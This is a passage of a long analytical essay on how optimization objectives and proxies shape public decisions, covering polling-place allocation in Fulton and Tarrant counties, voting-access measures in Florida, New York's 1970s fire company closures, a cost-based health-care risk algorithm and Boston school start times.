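The optimizer could move check-in workers and booths between sites, using no more than the current rule's totals of 55 workers and 306 booths. For each site, Spence and colleagues multiplied the average wait by six and added the longest wait, then minimised the sum over all 20 sites. They chose six to bring the two numbers to a similar size, but the choice is also a judgement about how much a minute of average wait matters compared with a minute of the longest wait. Their formula also counts each site's average equally, whether 45 people vote there or 1,391.

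The average time voters spent at the polling place fell from 50 minutes to 41. Both figures include about 11 minutes to check in, mark the ballot and scan it, so the average wait fell by roughly a quarter. Ten of the 20 sites improved, but results varied greatly between sites.

| Polling place | Registered voters | Election Day voters | Check-in workers | Booths | Average visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
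| Mountain Park | 460 | 265 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 8 | 167 → 11 minutes |
| Hoyt Smith | 3,769 | 746 | 3 → 2 | 16 → 12 | 15 → 47 minutes |
| Ormewood Park | 4,416 | 1,391 | 3 → 3 | 18 → 15 | 204 → 202 minutes |
| Tracey Wyatt | 2,832 | 45 | 2 → 5 | 12 → 26 | 11 → 11 minutes |

Registration is a poor basis for dividing up booths because the share of registered voters who come on Election Day varies widely. At Mountain Park more than half came, while in some other places only 2% to 7% did. Mountain Park's two booths could serve about 180 people in 12 hours if each ballot took 8 minutes, but 265 came. Peachtree Road, with 8,671 registered voters, had 35 booths for the 592 people who came.

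At Hoyt Smith the average visit tripled, and the longest rose from 37 minutes to 83. This contradicts Spence and colleagues' conclusion that other allocations can lower the overall average without depriving any precinct of what it needs. With two workers, the site could check in about 60 people an hour, slightly fewer than arrived on average. Tracey Wyatt, which had 45 voters all day, gained three check-in workers and 14 booths that it did not need. Sending one of those workers back to Hoyt Smith would almost certainly have been better.

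The search was too limited to find such improvements reliably. The optimizer had 40 numbers to set and tried at most 600 combinations. It tested each one in only six simulated elections at first. After further testing, 17 combinations were still too close to separate, and Spence and colleagues picked the one with the lowest average time. Officials who use this kind of software should check the plan by eye, because it can contain obvious waste even when its overall score is good.

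No allocation of workers and booths could have prevented long waits at Ormewood Park. A scanner with those stops can handle about 75 ballots an hour, or 900 in a 12-hour day, and 1,391 people came to vote. The site needed a second scanner, but Spence and colleagues had set the number at one, so the optimizer could not add it. What a planner allows the software to change can matter as much as the objective.

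Spence and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that gives extra equipment to sites with sharp peaks as well as those with many registered voters. The best version shortened the average visit by 8%, less than half the improvement from the full search, but an election office could calculate the allocation in a spreadsheet. These results are all simulated, so a county would need to compare them with measured waits before relying on them. Macht lists free tools, including a U.S. Election Assistance Commission simulator that uses observations from elections between 2018 and 2024.

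### Choosing sites and staff together

A county that chooses its sites only by distance can create long lines without noticing. Suppose 95 voters an hour come from the three towns in the same proportions as before, so 57 live at km 0 and 38 at km 4 or km 20. The county has two check-in desks and can open two of its three suitable buildings, which are at km 0, km 4 and km 10. The pair with the shortest average journey is km 0 and km 4, so the county opens those two with one desk at each. Everyone uses the nearest site.

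| Plan | Average journey | Average wait, km 0 residents | Average wait, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One desk at km 0 and one at km 4 | 1.6 km | 19 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Two desks at km 0 | 3.2 km | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

The steady-state formula gives an average wait of 12 minutes with two sites. Putting both desks at km 0 cuts the wait to 1.7 minutes but adds 1.6 km to the average journey, or about two and a half minutes at 40 km an hour. The single site is clearly better on total time.

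But all the benefit goes to group X, the residents of km 0. Group Y has to travel 4 km further, about six minutes by car and much longer on foot, and its wait stays the same. A planner who adds travel and waiting time together would shift time from one group to the other without seeing it in the total.

Closing sites shortens lines only if the staff and machines move to the sites that remain. Suppose a county merges two sites that each have 50 arrivals an hour and one desk that can serve 60. If it keeps both desks, the average wait falls from 5 minutes to 2.3. If it keeps only one to save money, 100 people will arrive every hour and the line will grow by 40 people an hour. Pettigrew warned Congress about this kind of saving. He added that a building may be too small for the extra voters even if the equipment moves with them.

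Tarrant County, Texas, cut its Election Day polling places by 30% before the November 2026 midterms. In *Voters in battleground Texas county face longer waits*, Rice (2026) reports that during the morning rush, the county's website listed waits of about an hour at 18 sites and closer to two hours at another eight. Rice blames the Republican officials who made the cut, but it is hard to say how much of the waiting the closures caused without knowing how the county redistributed its equipment or how long the lines would have been with more sites.

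The model in *Optimal Consolidation of Polling Locations* chooses which sites to keep, assigns precincts to them and divides up the equipment, all at the same time. It minimises extra travel subject to a limit on waiting. That limit is a chance constraint, which must hold with at least a set probability, so it covers most voters but not necessarily all. Officials could use the model to prepare plans for emergencies, such as the floods and storms that closed a handful of polling places in November 2026.

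If "most" meant 90% of voters across a county with ten equally busy sites, a plan could satisfy the constraint even if everyone at one site waited for hours. Applying the limit to each site separately would prevent that, but the county might then need more equipment, or voters might have to travel further.

Extra equipment would be the better choice for the three towns. If km 0 had a second desk and the site at km 4 stayed open, the average wait at km 0 would fall from 19 minutes to less than half a minute, and nobody would have to travel further.

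## Does the way access is measured change who appears worst off?

A planner who wants to help the people with the worst access must first choose how to measure it, and in Florida that choice changes which group appears worst off. *Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities*, by Mohsen Abbasi, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and three colleagues, compares several measures for the 2020 election. White Floridians had the longest journeys in miles. Black Floridians had longer journeys than white Floridians relative to the distance to the nearest school or library. Hispanic Floridians had the longest journeys relative to how far apart people in a precinct live.

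### Three measures of the same journey

The researchers mapped 11.8 million Florida voters and matched each one to their precinct's polling place. Florida's voter rolls include race, so they could compare racial groups directly. They dropped about a fifth of voters because mapping software could not find the home or the polling place, but this barely changed the racial makeup of the data.

They began with the straight-line distance from each voter's home to the polling place. They then divided it by the distance to the nearest school or library, so a score of 2 means the polling place is twice as far away as the nearest of those buildings. As an alternative, they divided the polling place distance by the median distance between the voter and everyone else in the precinct, which is short in a city and long in the countryside.

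| Florida voters | Average distance | Relative to nearest school or library | Relative to other voters in the precinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | **1.26 miles** | 1.65 | 1.19 |
| Black | 0.87 miles | 1.98 | 1.20 |
| Hispanic | 0.89 miles | 1.86 | **1.35** |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.05 miles | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| American Indian | 1.24 miles | 1.76 | 1.15 |
| Multi-racial | 1.02 miles | **2.02** | 1.26 |

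Multi-racial voters score highest on the school and library measure, but they make up only 0.6% of the data. Among the larger groups, Black voters score highest.

The order changes because white Floridians are more likely to live in places where everything is far away. Suppose a rural voter lives three miles from both the nearest school and the polling place, while a city voter lives 0.3 miles from a school and 0.6 miles from the polling place. The rural voter travels five times as far to vote, but dividing each voter's distance to the polling place by their distance to the school gives the rural voter a score of 1 and the city voter a score of 2.

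In North Carolina, American Indian voters had the longest average journey, at 1.97 miles. When the researchers adjusted for the distance between voters, they had the lowest score, 0.92. A planner using the group objective would prioritize American Indian voters under the first measure but ignore them under the second.

The argument for measuring access in miles is that longer trips take more time and fuel, whatever distance a person is used to. This measure also draws attention to remote voters. White people made up 61% of the Florida voters in the data but 77% of the tenth who lived farthest from their polling place. The measure's weakness is that it counts a mile on foot the same as a mile by car.

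The researchers prefer the school and library measure because it compares the trip to vote with trips that people make anyway. Also, because counties often use schools and libraries as polling places, a score well above 1 suggests that the county could have used a closer building. But the measure can hide neglect, as the researchers acknowledge, if the same neighbourhoods also lack schools and libraries. For example, a voter who lives a mile from the polling place and half a mile from the nearest library has a score of 2. If that library closes and the next one is a mile away, the score improves to 1, although the trip to vote is no shorter.

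Adjusting for the distance between voters avoids relying on public buildings, but it can give strange results for people who live close together. The researchers give the example of a large apartment building, where most of a resident's fellow voters may live in the same building. The same problem arises if the three towns form one precinct. Most voters live at km 0, so the median distance from a resident there to the other voters is zero. If the polling place is at km 4, that resident's score is 4 divided by 0, which is infinitely bad. A resident of km 20 travels farther, 16 km, but scores 0.8.

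Even the choice between a mean and a median can change how large the gap between groups appears. Someone who lives 50 yards from a school and half a mile from the polling place scores almost 18, and a few such people can pull up a group's mean. The researchers therefore rely on the median. It still shows a gap in Florida, at 1.24 for Black voters, 1.26 for Hispanic voters and 1.09 for white voters. In North Carolina, the mean is 1.95 for Black voters and 1.69 for white voters, but the gap almost disappears with the median, which is 1.05 for Black voters and 1.01 for white voters.

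The researchers say that a planner cannot tell from numbers which measure is right. The choice is easier if the planner first decides what the measure is for. Travel time by the transport people use would be better than any of these three for finding those who have the hardest time voting. The school and library measure is more useful for finding places where a county has overlooked a closer building.

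### Optimizing one measure and reporting another

The researchers next used the group objective, with voters grouped by race, to look for better sites. The optimizer could choose from schools, libraries and existing polling places. It could not handle millions of voters, so the researchers built a small weighted sample of each racial group. They proved that any plan's score on the combined sample would be within a chosen percentage of its score on the full data.

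In Florida, the new sites would have cut the average journey from 1.26 to 0.91 miles for white voters, from 0.87 to 0.60 for Black voters and from 0.89 to 0.58 for Hispanic voters. The median score on the school and library measure would have fallen to exactly 1 for every group in both states. In Glades County, the gap between the groups with the longest and shortest median journeys would have shrunk from 6.26 miles to 1.21.

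The score of 1 is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any sensible plan would put a polling place in the nearest school or library for a large share of voters. The study's figures imply that Florida had about 3,440 polling places to fill, and the optimizer could choose from 4,499 schools and libraries, so a plan could open about three-quarters of them.

The optimizer was also minimising miles, not the researchers' preferred measure. White voters were the worst-served large group in Florida by distance, so the objective prioritised shortening their journeys. Black and Hispanic voters still benefited because the plan could move thousands of sites and shorten journeys almost everywhere. With only a few sites to place, the same objective could have put them in mostly white rural areas, even if the planner wanted to help the Black and Hispanic voters who looked worst off on the other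 measure.

The researchers also tried the worst-case objective, which aims to shorten the longest journey. It cut Florida's longest journey from 35 miles to 16 but raised Black voters' average journey slightly, from 0.87 to 0.92 miles. When they added a tight limit on the number of voters at each site, the longest journey rose to 50 miles, above the original 35, and Black voters' average rose to 3.19 miles. The limit forced some voters to travel past full sites, and the method guarantees only that the longest journey will be at most 49 times the best possible.

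### Load as a stand-in for waiting

The study had no records of waiting times, so the researchers used load, the number of registered voters per site. They averaged load over voters instead of sites, which gives crowded sites more weight. If one site has 1,000 voters and another has 3,000, the average over sites is 2,000, but the average over voters is 2,500.

By this measure, Black Floridians had less crowded polling places than white Floridians, with an average load of 4,160 against 4,805. Yet the phone data from 2016 showed longer visits in Black neighbourhoods nationally. The two results cover different places and years, so both may be right. But load could also give the wrong answer within a single county, because the researchers had to assume that every site can process votes at the same rate.

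Load also counts people who never come. In the Fulton County data, the share of a site's registered voters who came on Election Day ranged from 2% to more than half. A site with a load of 4,000 could therefore have 80 visitors or more than 2,000. Load doesn't show whether they all arrive before work, either.

The researchers capped the number of voters at each site to spread voters more evenly. Their method first places sites without a cap, then splits any site that exceeds the cap. If the cap is 3,000 and a site has 7,000 voters, the method replaces it with three sites. Lower caps require more buildings. The percentages below are based on the number of original polling places implied by the study's figures.

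| Cap on load | Extra sites in Florida | Extra sites in North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| 10% above the average site | 1,472 (43%) | 915 (48%) |
| 50% above | 690 (20%) | 432 (22%) |
| 90% above | 276 (8%) | 207 (11%) |

The extra sites did not shorten journeys. White Floridians travelled an average of 0.91 miles without a cap and 1.12 miles with the tightest cap, because the method assigns some people to a site farther from home when a nearer one is full.

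In North Carolina, Black and white voters had the same median load at the real polling places, but optimizing the group objective without a cap made it 12% higher for Black voters. The tightest cap reduced that difference to 2%. If load were a good proxy for waiting, the uncapped plan would have given Black voters shorter journeys but relatively longer lines.

The researchers suggest that a county could add voting booths to crowded sites instead of opening new sites. This is often cheaper, but an optimizer that minimises load would never select it, because adding booths doesn't change the number of voters assigned to each site.

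### Tarrant County closes 92 polling places

Since 2019, Tarrant County, Texas, has let voters use any polling place. Nobody has an assigned site, so the county cannot calculate load in the same way. Its 2026 dispute over polling places was about several other measures of access.

In August, the county's nonpartisan elections administrator, Clint Ludwig, proposed cutting Election Day sites from the 316 used in the 2022 midterms to 176. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that hundreds of people came to the meeting to object. The commissioners, including the Republicans, told Ludwig that 176 was too few. On September 1 they approved a revised list of 224 sites by three votes to two, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against. They also cut early voting sites from 50 to 47.

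Ludwig argued that countywide voting made some sites unnecessary and that closing little-used ones would save money. FOX 7 Austin's *Tarrant County approves reducing number of polling sites ahead of 2026 midterms* reported that supporters put the saving at $1 million. Some buildings had closed or did not meet disability requirements, and a new state law on storing equipment in locked rooms ruled out others. ABC News' *Plan to cut number of polling sites in a major Texas county* (2026) reported that the county also gave priority to accessible sites near bus stops. These are reasonable grounds for closing particular buildings, but they do not explain why the total should be 224.

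The commissioners had not agreed on how to choose that total. Roderick Miles, a Democrat, at first proposed 255 sites, according to KERA News' *How many voting sites does Tarrant County need?* (2026), while Manny Ramirez, a Republican, wanted to keep every 2022 site the county could still use. The Texas Tribune reported that at the September meeting, Republican Matt Krause called the demand for 316 sites "arbitrary" and asked why his colleagues did not want 400 or 700. His objection was reasonable, but it applied equally to 224 sites.

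Tim O'Hare, the Republican who heads the commissioners court, told ABC News in *Amid public outcry, Tarrant County, Texas cuts polling locations* (2026) that the plan had 54 more Election Day sites than state law required, which implies a minimum of 170. Texas lets counties with countywide voting open as few as one polling place for every two precincts, so combining precincts lowers the minimum. Civil-rights groups argued in Campaign Legal Center's *Tarrant County's Proposed Elimination of Poll Sites* (2026), a letter to the commissioners, that the county had no authority to combine precincts for this election. Without the combinations, its 707 precincts would require about 350 sites. Whether the plan is 54 sites above the minimum or about 130 below it therefore depends on whether the county can combine precincts.

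The groups also challenged the commissioners' claim that they wanted to remove sites that fewer than 20 people used. County records for November 2024 showed no such sites, and only eight with fewer than 100 Election Day voters. That was a presidential election, so some sites would have been quieter in a midterm. But low use cannot explain why the plan also dropped two libraries that each had nearly 300 reports of waits over half an hour in 2024, according to Campaign Legal Center.

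There is no evidence that software drew up the list. Ludwig said he based it on where people had voted in past elections and on whether buildings met operational and accessibility standards. But the county once had written rules that resembled a simple algorithm. They appear in Tarrant County Elections Administration's *Methodology and criteria for selecting locations for the Countywide Polling Place Program*, an undated document from a previous administrator. Sites with more than 500 Election Day votes in the last even-year November election went on a list to keep, and those with fewer than 100 went on a list to eliminate. Staff would consider closing sites less than two miles apart, but were more likely to keep those in precincts with many minority or older voters. They would also keep sites where many households had at most one car and the city had no public transport.

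When the rules conflicted, the administrator decided and had to justify the decision to the commissioners in writing. It is unclear whether the county still used these rules in 2026. If it did, the 100-vote rule would have marked only about eight sites for closure, based on the 2024 figures. Most of the 92 closures would have depended on the two-mile rule or the administrator's discretion.

### The distance between polling places

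O'Hare also said that Election Day sites would be an average of 1.56 miles apart. This is the distance between polling places, and it does not show how far anyone has to travel to vote. It grows as sites close, so if a county has polling places every mile along a road and closes every other one, the remaining sites are two miles apart.

Putting sites closer together does not necessarily shorten journeys either. Suppose the three towns can have two polling places. Sites at km 4 and km 10 are 6 km apart and give an average journey of 3.4 km. Moving the first site to km 0 increases the spacing to 10 km but reduces the average journey to 2.2 km, because most people live at km 0.

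Tackett (2026), in *Tarrant County Is Cutting 92 Voting Locations*, calculated that the average distance from a Tarrant County voting site to its nearest neighbour rose 35%, from 0.86 miles in 2022 to 1.16 under the new plan. Chris Tackett is a local critic of the cuts who publishes a political newsletter. His figure is lower than O'Hare's, presumably because the two used different methods. This spacing grows roughly with the square root of the area per site, so thinning out the 2022 sites evenly would have increased it by about 19%. The larger rise suggests that the county tended to close sites that were near others.

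That fits O'Hare's defence that the plan avoided the waste of having polling places across the street from each other. Closing one of two such sites barely changes anyone's journey. But sites also tend to be close together where people live close together and are more likely to walk. Tackett warned that measuring access by spacing could make those places look well served even after heavy cuts. The poorest quarter of zip codes lost about 41% of their 2022 sites under the plan, compared with 15% for the least poor quarter.

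After the election, *They Reduced Where We Could Vote* (Tackett, 2026) measured distance from where voters live. The trip to the nearest Election Day site had grown by 27% in the most heavily Black and Hispanic precincts and by 10% in the whitest ones. The difference is smaller in miles, probably because trips in the first group were shorter to begin with. Precincts with a Black and Hispanic majority have about 26% of the county's long-time voters but bore almost 30% of the total added distance, so their average voter had roughly a fifth more added distance than the average voter elsewhere. Both comparisons show a heavier burden on Black and Hispanic areas, but the percentage increases in trip length make it look much more unequal.

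### Turnout rose where the most sites closed

The cuts were uneven. In zip codes where at least 70% of residents are Black or Hispanic, Tackett counted 73 Election Day sites in 2022 and 24 in 2026. In zip codes where fewer than 30% of residents are Black or Hispanic, he counted 73 in both years. He had predicted that the closures would widen the turnout gap between neighbourhoods, but he reported that they had not.

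He followed 988,853 people who were registered for both elections. Turnout among them rose from 35% to 46% in the most heavily Black and Hispanic precincts and from 62% to 64% in the whitest. In the ten zip codes with the steepest cuts, it rose from 41.6% to 50.1%. Zip code 76103, one of the ten, had lost all its Election Day sites, and turnout there still rose by seven points.

These figures rule out a collapse in turnout, but the closures may still have kept some people from voting. Texas had a closely fought Senate race in 2026, and turnout might have risen even more if the sites had stayed open. The figures also cover only people who were registered both times, so they leave out new voters, who may find it harder to work out where to go.

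Tackett also looked at people who had voted on Election Day in 2022, since they seemed most likely to depend on a nearby site. About 75% voted again in 2026, with almost no difference between Black, Hispanic and white voters. Among those who voted again, 72% of people whose nearest site had not moved switched to early or postal voting, compared with 73% of those whose nearest site had moved more than half a mile. The closures therefore seem to have caused little of the switch. A stronger test would compare turnout among similar neighbours who did and did not lose a site, as the studies of precinct borders do.

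No independent researcher appears to have checked Tackett's analysis. News reports confirm the countywide totals, but not the figures by neighbourhood. His counts do not always match other critics' claims. A speaker at the September meeting said that zip code 76104 would have no polling places, while Tackett put its loss at 71%. Tackett opposes the cuts, but his findings on turnout went against his own prediction, which makes them more credible.

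Turnout does not measure how hard it was for people to vote. Tackett calculated that sites in the zip codes with the largest Black and Hispanic shares averaged 338 Election Day voters in 2022 and 500 in 2026. Voters do not arrive evenly, so lines can form even if one desk might handle the average load, which for 500 voters over a 12-hour day is about 42 an hour. Rice reported long morning lines across the county. One man told Rice that he had given up on voting before work and come back in the afternoon, which he could do because his job was flexible.

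Officials and critics disagree about what causes such lines. After voters waited up to half an hour at some sites in November 2025, Ludwig blamed voters' habits, not the number of sites, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Habits matter when people can choose where and when to vote, since half the voters at a crowded site might have found no line a mile away. But planners have to allow for those habits, and closing sites leaves voters with fewer alternatives.

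### When past turnout counts as demand

Ludwig told commissioners that his 2026 map concentrated sites "where voters choose to vote". A year earlier, he had based a cut from 331 sites to 216 on the 2023 election, in which about 12.5% of registered voters voted, ProPublica reported. Both plans treated past turnout as a measure of demand. This has some logic, because a polling place that almost nobody uses costs money that the county could spend on shortening lines elsewhere.

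Past turnout depends partly on where the polling sites were. Someone who stayed at home because the site was too far away is not counted, and someone who voted near work is counted as demand there. If the county then puts more sites where it recorded more ballots, a neighbourhood with few ballots can lose sites. Its residents may then vote elsewhere or not at all, so the next count makes the neighbourhood seem to need even fewer.

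Tackett's figures show how this could happen even while turnout rises. Election Day ballots cast at sites in the most heavily Black and Hispanic zip codes fell from 24,699 to 11,990, yet Election Day voting among residents fell by less than in the whitest precincts. Many residents must have voted at sites outside their neighbourhoods. After one more site dropped off the approved list, those zip codes had 24 of the county's 223 Election Day sites and recorded about 9% of its Election Day ballots. If the county divided 223 sites in proportion to those ballots, the same zip codes would get about 19.

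A rule based on ballots per site would have the opposite effect. The remaining sites in those zip codes now average 500 voters, the threshold for the "keep" list in the county's old written rules. Closing sites raised the number of voters at each remaining one, so this rule would tend to protect them.

The planner could also use the number of residents who voted, who are registered or who are eligible to vote. Suppose a county has 20 polling places to divide between two neighbourhoods, East and West.

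| Measure of demand | East | West | Sites for East and West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible residents | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 and 10 |
| Registered voters | 9,000 | 6,000 | 12 and 8 |
| Residents who voted last time | 6,000 | 2,000 | 15 and 5 |
| Election Day ballots cast at local sites | 1,800 | 200 | 18 and 2 |

Each measure gives West fewer sites than the one above it, although the two neighbourhoods have the same number of eligible residents. A county can't change registration as easily by closing a polling place, so using registration weakens the loop, but it still favours places where more people have already signed up. Counting eligible residents avoids that, but the county may then open sites that few people use.

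Before the 2025 vote, Ramirez told the Fort Worth Report, in an article published by ProPublica, that the formula for siting polling places "has to be scientific" and should use population and the distance to other sites. A published formula would make the county's choices easier to check. But a formula that allocates sites by population alone could still put all of a neighbourhood's sites in one corner, and distance to other sites is the same spacing measure that made the 2026 plan look better than it was. Adding the distance from each resident's home to the nearest open site would fix both problems, though the county would still have to choose an objective.

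## How have optimizers' objectives escaped notice in practice?

An objective can go unquestioned even when the formula containing it is published. In December 1974, New York City's fire commissioner explained to a federal court how a computer model had helped him choose eight fire companies to close. The judge treated the method as neutral science and refused to stop the closures. In other cases, an objective has gone unexamined because a company owned the model or because staff gradually changed what they measured.

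### How a choice drops out of sight

Planners often replace a goal with a proxy and then replace that proxy with another. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe this at a large US e-commerce company where one of them worked for six months. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a loan but had poor credit, and its manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. Staff decided that a good lead was someone to whom a particular dealer would lend. Few dealers reported their lending decisions, so staff turned to credit scores. They had scores for only about a tenth of the people, and only as rough ranges. Market research suggested that dealers were much more likely to lend to someone with a score above 500, so the task became predicting who was above 500.

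The company halted the project because the model could barely distinguish between people close to that line. Each substitution had been sensible, and nobody had hidden anything. Yet when a business analyst explained the failure, he talked about the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart, and no longer about what made a lead good. A county can similarly shift from considering access to polling places, to measuring distance to them, to measuring the spacing between them, which Tarrant County's officials cited in 2026.

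A value can also drop out of the objective unnoticed when a planner enters it as a constraint. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) compares two ways for a city to provide transport. A private operator might maximise profit while meeting a minimum level of service in poor neighbourhoods. A public agency might maximise access within a budget. Both models include access and money, but the operator has no reason to exceed the minimum if extra service would reduce its profit. Someone who saw access on the operator's list of requirements could easily assume the operator was trying to improve it.

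Some choices are made before the optimizer runs. Suppose a clerk removes the building at km 0 from the three-town county's list because its car park is small. The solver will then select km 4 as the site with the shortest average journey, which is correct for the sites still on the list. Sixty people will have to travel 4 km, and the output will not show that there is a building in their own town. If the clerk also removes km 4, the "optimal" site will be km 10. Laufer and colleagues point out that someone can make any decision optimal by narrowing the options enough and choosing a suitable objective. They add that a model alone cannot show whether its designer left something out carelessly or on purpose. An investigator would need emails, minutes or testimony to find out.

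Default settings are easy to overlook because the software runs even if no one chooses them. A planner who never opens the settings file still uses the value for inequality aversion that someone else chose. A county that reused the Fulton County simulation would also use its weight of six on the average wait.

Even when an agency publishes an average, the figure can hide the people who fare worst. Thomson (2012), writing in the magazine *Fire Engineering*, calculated that New York's fire companies took an average of four minutes and one second to reach serious fires between 2002 and 2010. A national guideline sets a travel time of four minutes for 90% of incidents, so an average close to four minutes doesn't show that the guideline was met. About 46% of New York's serious fires had a response time of more than four minutes.

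Finally, a supplier can keep its model private. The agency then sees the software's recommendations but not the objective it was optimizing, and residents may see even less.

### New York's fire companies

Fire alarms in New York nearly doubled between 1963 and 1968, from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while the number of firefighters hardly changed. The city hired the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its military work, to help the fire department cope. By 1974 the city was also in a severe budget crisis, and the mayor's office asked for more closures. The public goal was to save money with the least possible harm to fire protection. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes the project from the inside, since Peter Kolesar was on the RAND team.

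The team used response time as its main proxy for protection, and did so openly. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, discussed how internal measures of performance could stand in for wider ones. To estimate the effect of a closure, the team used a simple rule: the average distance a fire engine travels in a region is roughly proportional to

√(area / number of available companies)

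Losing one fire company raises the average distance by about 2.6% in a region with 20 available companies, and by about 12% in a region of the same size with five. On this measure, a closure does the least damage where companies are closest together.

*Towns v. Beame* (1974), the federal court's decision on the eight closures, quotes an affidavit in which Fire Commissioner John O'Hagan described how he used the model. His department divided the city into 21 regions with seven types of fire hazard. It looked for areas whose average response time was unusually low compared with similar areas, and chose companies to close there after calculating how each closure would affect distances, response times and workload.

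This resembles a parity objective because it takes companies from the areas with the fastest response until their response times are closer to those of other areas. It can conflict with the average objective. In a hypothetical example, areas A and B have the same type of hazard, and the city must close one company.

| Area | Serious fires a year | Average response now | Average response after a closure there | Extra minutes over all fires |
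|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 3.5 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 300 |
| B | 200 | 4.5 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 120 |

A planner who wants equal response times will close the company in A, while one who wants the shortest average response time across all fires will close the company in B, because A has five times as many fires. O'Hagan's comparison of similar areas and his workload check would have made such large differences less likely, but they did not remove the choice between the two objectives.

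The people who lost companies were disproportionately Black and Puerto Rican, though the court never determined by how much. The plaintiffs' witnesses said that seven of the eight areas were 90–99% minority, but the judge doubted that more than five were minority areas. An earlier lawsuit, *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), had challenged a plan to close six companies and relocate seven. The court record in that case indicated that two of the closures and five of the relocations were in what it called "ghetto areas".

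In 1974 the judge assumed for the sake of argument that the plaintiffs were right about all seven areas, and agreed that this would require an explanation from the city. He accepted the city's explanation because the city had relied on "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data", and he called the location of the closures "a fortuitous circumstance".

This was less of a coincidence than it seems. A search for unusually fast response times tends to find places with many fire companies, and New York had recently added companies where there were many fires. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an extract from a book by two of RAND's main critics, reports that pressure from the firefighters' unions led the city to open 16 companies in poor neighbourhoods in 1968. Thomson argues that for decades the department continued to add companies where there were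 many fires, which lowered response times and then made those companies look expendable when money was short. Of the 26 closures that the city carried out in 2003 or proposed in 2011, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

The judge's reasoning was sounder on the legal question than on the scientific one. He had to decide whether the city had discriminated by race, and he said he would not judge the wisdom of its policy. But data can only predict how each closure would affect response times. Somebody had to decide that similar areas should have similar response times, and that decision was open to argument.

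Green and Kolesar write that the analysis helped the city defeat the lawsuits, and that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. They also acknowledge that other considerations, "some overtly political", affected the decisions.

The RAND team did produce a tool that made the choice between these objectives easier to see. Kenneth Rider's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies in New York City* (1976) let managers adjust a number to favor either the shortest travel time for the whole city or equal average times across regions. At one setting, the model closely reproduced the city's existing allocation, so the department had already been making a particular trade-off between the two goals, whether or not anyone had written it down.

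How much harm the closures did is disputed. Wallace and Wallace blame them for an epidemic of building fires that destroyed much of the housing in poor neighbourhoods. In *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, a rebuttal of a book that makes a similar case, Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe defends O'Hagan, who appears to have been a relative. She writes that RAND "was not in the room when the decisions were made", and that the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977. Her count starts before the cuts, so it includes the expansion of the late 1960s. RAND's own *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) states that recent changes to the city's fire companies were partly based on RAND's analysis. But Wolfe is right that fires were rising fast before the closures began, so the closures cannot explain the whole crisis, though they could have made it worse.

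There is better evidence about the proxy. In a 1975 article that Thomson quotes, the RAND team presumed that faster responses would save lives and property "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". The institute tested part of this assumption in *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), using records of 115,000 building fires. In nine of ten cases, fires were more likely to be serious on arrival when the first company had travelled further. The proxy was therefore reasonable, although the report came out after most of the cuts. Critics complained that the team had checked its formulas mainly against its own simulation instead of real losses. New York's objective was defensible but incomplete, since equal response times do not mean equal danger. The city nevertheless presented it as the only possible objective.

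### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. The stated goal is to help the people who need it most. To find them, many organisations use software that gives each patient a risk score. Laufer and colleagues put the number of Americans affected at 200 million a year.

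The developer of one widely used algorithm trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Cost was a convenient proxy for medical need, because insurers already record it and sicker people's care usually costs more. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have more difficulty getting care. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of treatment, but one can get only $7,000 of it. An algorithm that predicts costs correctly will give that patient lower priority.

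Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues discovered the problem and reported it in *Science* in 2019. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had the same chance of qualifying, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

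The researchers could trace the cause because they had unusual access to a commercial product. Laufer and colleagues quote them as saying they could see the algorithm's "inputs and outputs as well as its objective function". With only the scores, the researchers could have shown that Black patients were sicker at the same score but would have had to guess why.

The researchers then worked with the developer on a version that used the same kind of algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost instead. In the developer's national data, this reduced the researchers' measure of bias by 84%.

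This is the clearest example here of a wrong objective. The cost data were accurate enough, and the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed a problem. Passi and Barocas warn that testing a model against the same flawed measure used to train it cannot reveal the flaw. An insurer could reply that predicting costs makes more sense if the programme's purpose is to save money. But that would be a different public goal, and the insurer would have to tell doctors and patients about it.

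Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, explain why such systems appeal to officials. A rule based on predicting an outcome as accurately as possible appears to reflect facts about the world instead of somebody's judgement. This "seems to remove politics from policymaking", they write, although someone still has to choose which outcome to predict. They would make developers show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. Their argument concerns predictions about individuals, so it does not apply directly to software that chooses sites, but a siting tool can seem neutral in the same way.

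### Boston's school start times

Boston wanted its teenagers to start school later, because early starts deprive them of sleep. It also wanted to spend less on school buses and have younger children finish earlier in the afternoon. These goals conflict because a bus can serve several schools only if they start at different times.

Suppose a district has 300 bus runs each morning and each run takes an hour. If a third of the runs serve schools that start at 7:30, a third at 8:30 and a third at 9:30, 100 buses are enough. Now suppose all the 7:30 schools are high schools and the district moves them to 8:30. It will need 200 buses for that hour, and will have to pay for the extra 100, unless it moves other schools to 7:30.

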